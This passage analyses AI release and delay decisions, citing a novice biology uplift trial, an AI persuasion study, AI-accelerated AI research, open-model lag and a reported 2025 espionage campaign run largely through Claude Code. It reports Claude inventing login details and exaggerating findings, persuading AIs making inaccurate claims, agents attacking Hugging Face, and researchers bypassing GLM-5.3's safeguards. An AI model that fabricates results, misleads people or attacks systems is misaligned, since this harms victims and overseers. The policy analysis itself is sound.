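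Deciding whether to release the tool at all usually requires less detailed foresight. If a biology assistant might help an untrained person start an epidemic, the company needs to identify a credible kind of harm, have some evidence that the assistant has the relevant ability, and have an idea of how bad the result could be. It doesn't need to know which question that person would ask. Several companies decided on this basis in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, they released new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons.

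A maker learns very little from identifying a kind of harm that every product could cause. Any program that improves writing could help with fraud, so a maker who held back each tool for that reason would never release one. The maker of a literature assistant would learn more from estimating how much more fraud it would make possible and whether banks and the police could cope. The kind of harm is a reason to look closer, but it can justify restraint on its own only when the worst case is extreme.

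Some dangerous uses involve kinds of harm that nobody has listed, so nobody will test for them. In the earlier release example, this means that *q*, the share of harmful tools that tests expose, can hardly exceed the share whose kind of harm somebody has named. If makers think of the right kind of harm for 70% of harmful tools, even perfect tests for everything on their lists will miss the other 30%. In joint recommendations, OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models*, several AI developers concede that in some cases no amount of prevention can eliminate unintended harm.

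*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* recommends that companies monitor how people use an assistant after release and be able to disable its functions, or its connections to other software, when an unforeseen misuse appears. This is close to what Collingridge advised, and it works only if the maker still controls the assistant. A maker with good reason to trust its list of possible harms can reasonably give up some of that control. But a maker whose tool has surprised it twice during testing should expect the public to find another unforeseen use, and would be unwise to give up control by publishing the weights.

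## How much do the tools add to what people could already do?

The maker of an AI assistant may foresee that fraud rings will draft emails with it but not know how much fraud its release would add, because the rings might have written the emails anyway. The amount depends on the assistant's uplift, which is how much it adds to what people could already do. Researchers have measured uplift, or something close to it, in a biology laboratory and in thousands of online conversations. Most of the evidence about uplift in AI research comes from companies describing their own work, and the evidence about spying and fraud comes mainly from individual cases.

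### Novices in a biology laboratory

The most serious fear about the biology assistant in the earlier example was that it could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a harmless version of this. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the making of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so that screening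 can't explain the outcome.

The main outcome was success at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row, four successes against five, is too small to be evidence that AI made people worse. AI clearly seems to have helped only with growing cells. People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, but the difference in success rates is statistically significant only among people who attended regularly.

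Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest decrease, no change or more than a doubling. Using the model, they estimated the probability of some gain at about 86%.

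AI helped people more with starting the tasks than with finishing them. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of those stages, more people in the AI group than in the comparison group reached the stage. People who got further in eight weeks might have succeeded in sixteen, but the trial couldn't test that.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. During the study, people who had AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

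The trial was too small to reliably detect a gain that would alarm a health agency. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is a poor guide to the risk from a new model. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old. They had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But participants also didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so even those who succeeded were far from able to make a virus on their own. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

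Anthropic's account of a later model is more alarming. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This doesn't contradict the trial, which involved a different model and different users. A weapons programme has trained staff who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. But the statement is a company's judgement about its own product, and it includes no success rate to compare with Hong and colleagues' figures. A trial of experienced biologists with a 2026 model would be much more informative about this danger than another trial of novices.

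### Debate champions and professional canvassers

A language model can do the whole job of persuading someone in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 15 minutes, then rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of several AI models, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

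Hackenburg and colleagues gave the human experts a good chance to do well. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a £1,000 prize.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
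|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an earlier persuasion contest | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

A few points on a 100-point scale were enough to change many people's positions. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person.

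Practice against the AI did little to help the debaters. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions in which they could argue with it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they moved opinion by about one point more than before, a difference that could be due to chance.

The AI normally sent messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short and as slowly as a debater's, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims a persuader made predicted very well how far opinion moved, and did so better than the number of true claims. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader's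 claims were inaccurate.

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which their company had once raised over £800,000. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of the effect on opinion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. This would disappoint a government that hopes to change public opinion permanently, but it matters less to a fraudster, who needs the victim to believe the story only until the money is sent.

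These are strong results for written conversations between strangers, but the experiments don't measure what a thinking tool adds to a person's abilities. The AI replaced the human persuader, and nobody tested a debater with an AI assistant. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text. The results are therefore most relevant to an organisation that lets AI run its conversations, as the scammers did with the flirtatious receptionist in OpenAI's "Date Bait" case.

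The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid for their time, whereas a propagandist first has to get people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that for mass persuasion, the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each message is. The uneven reach of the AI-written posts that OpenAI studied supports this.

A company that hosts a model could limit the length and speed of its messages, though this would inconvenience everyone who wants a long answer quickly. But the slowed AI still did as well as coached debaters, and anyone with enough money can run thousands of copies of it at once. So the limit would reduce the effect of each conversation but would not make skilled persuaders scarce again.

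### Whether AI tools speed up AI research

Kees and Janus feared that thinking tools would help people build more powerful AI. In 2024, *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* argued that such tools would help alignment research more, because so much of it is reading, writing and argument. It made an exception for mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model and looks more like general AI research.

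A proper test of this claim would give both kinds of researcher the same tool and compare how much faster each group worked. The available figures come mostly from AI companies, especially Anthropic, and usually combine the two kinds of research. Most of the figures below are from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), but the figure for research that Claude "leads" is from a later Anthropic report.

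| Anthropic's figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% of new code, May 2026 | Claude's share of the code that the company adds to its main codebase | How much longer the work would have taken without Claude |
| 8 times as much code per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | Lines added per day, compared with 2024 | Whether the extra code was worth writing |
| 4 times as much output, March 2026 | The median estimate by 130 research staff, compared with having no AI | Whether people can judge this about themselves |
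| 26% of AI research and development, August 2026 | The share in which Claude does most of a task while a person supervises | Whether research as a whole goes faster |

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold. People often misjudge how much AI helps them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and an influential 2025 study in which AI made software engineers less productive.

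Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the 26% comes from Anthropic rating its own work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, using internal records that included Slack messages. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, which Claude didn't reach in any kind of work that Anthropic measured. The share was under 1% in February, so the increase is large even if the ratings are rough.

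Spending on AI has also risen steeply at OpenAI. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart showing that the median researcher's use of coding agents, programs that write and run code by themselves, rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. The chart doesn't show what OpenAI gained from this spending.

Tests on fixed tasks avoid some of these problems, but the results depend heavily on the task. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic points out that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves.

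The research nonprofit METR tested AI models from a harder starting point. According to The Decoder, it had six models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a project to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had already found most of the improvements that together made training 33 times as fast, and METR estimates very roughly that each further 1% takes a person 16 hours. With a budget of up to $10,000, the models made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think agents have so far found only the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit.

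Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive path, and asked a model what it would have done instead. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the best evidence that AI progress may accelerate, but don't mention how Anthropic selected the moments. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the second copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

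Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that estimate covered only well-specified tasks, so both findings may be right.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when help from AI would keep accelerating AI progress without any more staff or computing power. In their model, a more capable AI adds to research effort, the extra effort produces more efficient algorithms, and those produce a still more capable AI. The acceleration sustains itself if

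(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

The first term is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks. Capability rises by about 6.5 points each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, so the third term is 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

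Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes research staff four times as productive, as they estimated, each point added about 9% to their productivity, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The whole product is then about 0.56. If the true gain is only twofold, each point added about 4%. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make researchers roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points.

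This is reassuring about the recent past, but Cunningham and colleagues stress that the estimate is very rough and that the value of each additional point is probably rising. In a METR note (2026), two of them write that the most uncertain link is how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as models improve. They don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, but they list things that could stop one, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments.

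But Kees and Janus's worry doesn't depend on a self-sustaining acceleration. In the earlier example with invented dates, a tool that made capabilities work 10% faster used up alignment's lead. Even the lowest survey estimate of the gain for people using the tools, 1.4 times, is well above that. The gain in research as a whole would be smaller, because experiments still take time and computing power.

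There is some evidence about what alignment researchers gained. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in one week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research but about 12% of the part driven by AI agents, so safety research relied on agents about twice as heavily as the company's other research did. This slightly favours the developer's claim, because a race between two fields depends on how much each speeds up in proportion to its own pace. But the figures cover only one week, and heavy use of agents doesn't necessarily lead to more results. Anthropic also notes that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety research, which can take a lot of time but little computing power.

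Anthropic's best example of a gain in alignment research comes from work on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best results they could expect. Agents running on Claude then closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

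The agents did well at a safety problem that had a numerical score and that they could work on by running experiments. The developer associated that kind of work with capabilities research. Anthropic reports that Claude is still much weaker than people at deciding which problems matter, a skill central to the more philosophical side of alignment.

The developer's reasoning has held up poorly, though nobody has shown that the conclusion is false. The developer thought that coding tools were already good in 2024 and that the next gains would come in reading and writing, but many of the largest reported gains since then have been in code and experiments. An interface for notes and drafts might still help alignment researchers more, but a maker who publishes one for that reason is guessing.

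### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the attackers had to check its results.

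Security researchers complained that the report left out technical evidence that would let other defenders verify the account or look for the same intruders. Some doubted that the AI was as independent as Anthropic claimed. Others pointed out that the attackers mostly used hacking software that was already freely available. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how people read the story, since it sells AI for defence.

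Even if the 80 to 90% figure is accurate, it measures the AI's share of the work, and the uplift could be much smaller or larger. If the attackers' own time was all that held them back, the same people could have attempted five to ten times as many attacks. If they already had plenty of staff, the AI may have saved them little more than some wages. Applying the marginal-risk framework described earlier requires knowing what the group would have done without Claude, which can't be determined from Anthropic's report. Similarly, Claude wrote over 80% of the code for Anthropic's staff, but they didn't become five times as productive, because they still had to review it and reviewing became a new bottleneck.

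The same question applies to the cases OpenAI has reported. The "False Witness" scammers used ChatGPT mostly for translation. ChatGPT added very little if they would otherwise have used a free translation website, but it may have made the scam possible if they would have needed to hire a translator who could keep a secret.

Covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 among their sources for this. These conversations resemble their experiments much more closely than mass-produced social media posts do. But an AI company can usually see only what its own model wrote, so it may never learn whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

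### Why trials and case reports disagree

The biology trial and the threat reports can both be accurate and still leave readers with different impressions. Someone who read only the trial might conclude that AI adds little to what criminals can do, but from the threat reports alone they might think it is behind a wave of new crime.

Suppose 10,000 people attempt a crime, and 10 would succeed without AI and 20 with it. AI would double the number of successful crimes, but in a trial with 77 of these people using AI and 77 working without it, there is about a 79% chance that nobody in either group would succeed and the researchers would find no effect. If all 10,000 used the same company's model, the company's investigators could find up to 20 successful crimes committed with AI, but they could not tell that half would have happened anyway.

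Trials also fix the task in advance. Hong and colleagues' participants had to assemble DNA even though the models were bad at helping with it. A criminal who finds that AI is no use for one crime can choose another, so real cases tend to involve work that AI does well. Hackenburg and colleagues happened to test a task that suits language models very well, and found a large effect.

Trials and threat reports also describe different people. A trial reports the average result for everyone in a group, and the AI group in the biology trial included people who barely used the models as well as people who used them constantly. A threat report usually describes people who got far enough to attract attention. However, the heaviest users in the biology trial were no more successful at growing cells than the others, so persistence doesn't guarantee a large gain.

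Threat reports can also understate the danger, because a company is more likely to catch a careless scammer than a careful professional, and it can't monitor downloaded models.

In a few cases, we can compare what a tool did with what people had done without it. Nobody had reported the old flaw in OpenBSD in the 27 years before Claude Mythos Preview found it, which is decent evidence of what people could do without the model. The evidence isn't perfect, because someone might have found the flaw and kept it secret, or nobody might have looked very hard. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing. It is hard to believe that people with ordinary tools would have found most of them in that time.

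Companies could make their other cases more useful by reporting how many accounts were used to attempt a particular misuse, how many of those accounts had no success, and what the successful users had been doing before they had AI. Researchers could then design trials around the tasks that real attackers choose. They could, for example, give experienced security testers several weeks to find flaws in a practice network, with half using the AI and half using their usual software. Such a trial would show much more about the next espionage campaign than a test of beginners, and the company could run it before release.

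## What does a delay buy, and what does it cost?

A company that spends months testing a tool before release keeps it from everyone who would have used it well. The delay also keeps the tool's abilities from people who would misuse them, but only until somebody else offers the same abilities. So the company needs some idea of how far ahead of its rivals it is.

### How far open models lag behind

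Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the best open-weight AI models lagged the leading models in general ability by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. A similar comparison for January 2023 to October 2025 had found an average lag of three months.

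Four months is probably too low. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if the older model's lead could plausibly have been due to chance. When it required the open model to have a higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers focus on the public ones. In addition, companies don't always release their best closed models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. However, it warns that some private results may be unfair to open models, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies that may degrade them.

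The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, it got about as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

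AISI trusts the short tasks more than the simulated networks, because it has only a few networks and can't tell whether a model that gets stuck on one lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. The networks also have no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI didn't use special methods to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure, from October 2026. The best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

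A lag in months measures how long ago the best closed models were at the open model's level, and they may have improved a great deal since. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but it scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model scored 60. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI said its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April.

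Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, came close to matching Mythos Preview within about five months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that GLM-5.3 can build a complete cyberattack by itself, as Mythos Preview can. According to Constantin, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February, so it was about seven months ahead of the open equivalent. Anthropic could not have kept the ability out of general use for much longer than that just by holding back its own models.

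These figures are for models, and nobody seems to have measured how long others take to copy an interface such as Loom. It could take a weekend or several years, depending on whether anyone else has seen the interface or has the same idea.

### What a maker can take back

A company that hosts a tool can ban a user, turn off a function or go back to a smaller group of customers. AISI points out that these measures, as well as monitoring and misuse classifiers, require the developer to control access, and that publishing the weights permanently gives up that control. People with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

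Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells Claude, so an independent replication would be more convincing. Even with much better safeguards, Zhipu AI could not have recalled GLM-5.3.

Users also benefit when a release can't be withdrawn. A company that restricts access to a hosted tool after discovering misuse may take it away from thousands of people who did nothing wrong.

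Theft can make a hosted tool as hard to recall as an open one. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the classifiers on the company's servers. Delaying release doesn't avoid this risk, because the weights exist as soon as the company has trained the model. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training protects better against theft, since there are no weights to steal yet, but it leaves safety researchers without a new model to study.

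Imitators can copy a hosted model without stealing it, by training their own model on its outputs, a method called distillation. Keeping the model private prevents most of this, but once the company offers it to the public, it can only ban the accounts it catches. The company can later withdraw its own model, but not the copies that others have already made.

### When waiting stops paying

In the earlier example of the biology assistant, waiting a year was worthwhile if

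q(1 − r) > 0.225

where q is the chance that tests expose a harmful tool and r is the chance that a rival releases an equivalent tool first. The lags above can help a company guess r, but the values used here are assumptions, and they apply only to a company at the frontier.

For a one-month delay, r might be 0.1, because a rival has little time to catch up. For a six-month delay, r depends heavily on the lag. If an open equivalent is equally likely to appear at any time between four and seven months, as AISI's range might suggest, r is two thirds. If the lag is six to seven months, r might be only 0.2, to allow for an unusually quick rival. If the lag is typically four months, r might be 0.9.

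The threshold of 0.225 also assumes that waiting loses a fifth of the tool's benefits, which was the assumed loss for a whole year. A shorter delay could still lose that much if the tool is most useful in its first few months, before better ones replace it. If the loss is instead proportional to the length of the delay, the threshold falls to about 0.02 for one month and 0.11 for six. The table shows how good the tests have to be under each assumption.

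| Length of the delay | Assumed r | q needed if the delay costs a fifth of the benefits | q needed if the cost is proportional to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Six months, with a lag of six to seven | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Six months, with a lag of four to seven | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Six months, with a lag of about four | 0.9 | No test is good enough | No test is good enough |

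If the loss from a delay is proportional to its length, a month of tests is worthwhile even if it exposes only one harmful tool in 50. A six-month delay stops being worthwhile altogether once r reaches about 0.89, or 0.775 if the delay loses a fifth of the benefits.

A longer delay also gives testers more time, so q rises along with r. Suppose tests expose 30% of harmful tools after one month, 50% after three and 60% after six, while r is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.67 at those times. If the loss from waiting is proportional to time, the gain over immediate release is 2.0 after one month, 2.8 after three and 0.7 after six. In this example the company should stop at about three months, because later tests expose too few additional harmful tools to make up for the growing chance that a rival releases first.

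The condition counts only harm that the company prevents by cancelling the release. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and that preparation can justify a delay even if a rival is certain to release an equivalent eventually. In the example, a four-month delay forgoes 0.6 in expected benefits, and the tool has a 10% chance of causing harm of 80. The delay is therefore worthwhile if defenders use it to reduce the eventual harm by more than 6, or 7.5%.

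### Competition and the pledge to pause

A competitor has overtaken Anthropic during a delay before. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said the company had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. Claude came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. The delay gave Anthropic time to study its model, but by then the public already had a chat assistant.

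In February 2026, competition led Anthropic to remove its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This change makes some sense, because a company without a lead faces a high r and so prevents little harm by stopping alone. But the condition assumes that a second dangerous release does no additional damage. If two poorly protected models would do more harm than one, a company can reduce the total by pausing even when it is behind. The new policy also makes coordination harder, because neither of two roughly level companies will pause if each requires a clear lead first.

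Anthropic's later delays went further than the weakened pledge seems to require. Amodei said in November that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI. The six-week training delay uses up roughly an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size.

Rules that applied to every developer would reduce r directly. In the table's third row, cutting r from two thirds to one third would halve the required q, from 0.34 to 0.17, if the loss from waiting is proportional to time. A company could then justify the same delay with much weaker tests, and would lose less business by waiting.

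According to Johnson, Amodei has suggested two ways to slow the whole industry. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training and release of models that lack matching safeguards. He prefers the second because it would give companies an incentive to build safer technology. Amodei also wants to require technical testing for frontier models, as for aeroplanes. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports his argument that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

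American rules wouldn't bind Zhipu AI, but AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that they would still slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This is plausible for companies that depend on copying, but those that make their own advances could use the time to catch up. Rules that covered only hosted models would also miss open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed frontier models, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it doesn't cover open ones.

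A company that asks for rules may also hope to shape them in its favour. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University sees real momentum for a slowdown but warns against letting companies capture regulation for their own benefit. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thinks governments should lead, and complains that as AI companies talk more about slowing down, less actually changes.

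### Who pays for the wait

A delay first harms the people who would have benefited from the tool, such as the patients in the biology example. Nobody appears to have estimated this harm for any of the 2026 delays, so a company that says its delay did little harm is guessing.

The company's own loss is easier to describe, though there is no good figure for it either. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that by holding back its Mythos-class models until June, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", but he didn't estimate what that was worth. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the training delay. Share prices move for many reasons, especially within two weeks of a stock market debut, but investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster.

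A delay also keeps tools from defenders outside the chosen group. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents attacked it in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, considers this overstated because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both points are reasonable. A hospital that is slow to use a new tool gains little from getting it early, but Hugging Face could use one during an attack.

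There is an estimate for one part of the defenders' loss. AISI compared what open and closed models cost on hacking tasks that both completed every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, also a Chinese open model, cost $0.28. Without a comparable open model, a small security team might pay between two and a half and 45 times as much for the same work. These are advertised prices, and criminals save just as much as defenders do. The figures also reflect the cost of doing without open models in general, which isn't quite the same as the cost of delaying one hosted tool.

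Delay can also concentrate power. From April to June, Anthropic and its chosen partners could use a capability their competitors lacked. Early access lets a large software company repair its products, as intended, but the company also learns to use the tool before smaller firms do. There is no good estimate of how much influence or money such access brings.

The problem is worse if the company keeps using the tool for its own research. Suppose a private model makes a company's researchers 20% faster. After six months they will have done more than seven months' work at their old pace. The company's lead over outsiders will have grown during the delay, though it may look cautious to them because it has released nothing.

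Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to develop later ones helps a little with this. Scripps News reports that Amodei also wants risk assessments to cover models that companies use internally. That would help the public learn what models a company has, but wouldn't give anyone else access to them. A company that wants to avoid concentrating power could set a date in advance for widening access, and postpone it only if its tests find a specific danger.

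### What has to happen during a delay

After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Barez asked what people should do with a pause if they get one. A delay only postpones the harm unless people use the time to prepare for the tool's release. A company could test its tool and improve the safeguards, software makers could repair flaws, and governments could write laws.

Anthropic improved its safeguards during the Mythos delay, but in the autumn it had to pause launches again to improve its classifiers. Each large improvement in capability may therefore need another delay, because the work done during the previous one may not be enough.

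Barez warns that a developer can train a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem without fixing the underlying cause, so OpenAI would need new tests to show that GPT-6.1 Astra had really improved. He also wants independent oversight, so that the decision doesn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Anthropic has taken a step towards this by giving evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to that of its employees. But the company has said only that it will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An outside evaluator could check that progress much more easily against a published target.

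Fasano and colleagues report that the Mythos delay also gave trusted defenders time to look for software flaws before attackers had access to similar models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities jumped after Mythos. This is good evidence that defenders used the time, but a disclosed flaw is still dangerous until users install the fix.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers, because they can study it to learn where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Companies could use a delay to find ways to get fixes installed sooner after publication, as well as to look for more flaws.

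A company can monitor misuse during a delay only if it gives some outsiders access. Amodei says Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. That suggests monitoring can be useful, although people outside Anthropic can't tell how serious the attempts were or how many others it missed.

Law has moved more slowly. States including California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI companies to be more open about safety. In September, several leading companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump to police themselves. Amodei's plan for binding rules was still an early outline at the end of November, although Johnson reports that the leader of the House Democrats had promised to make AI regulation a top priority. One company can hardly keep a tool private until Congress acts, but several companies might use a short delay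 to agree on common rules.

The Mythos delay has the clearest results of any delay in 2026. Defenders got about five months between the model's announcement and a comparable open release, and they found thousands of flaws in that time. Nobody has shown how much harder this made it to attack systems. Researchers could measure this by giving GLM-5.3 the April and September versions of the same programs and counting how many working attacks it can build against each. They would also need to know how many people were still using the April versions.
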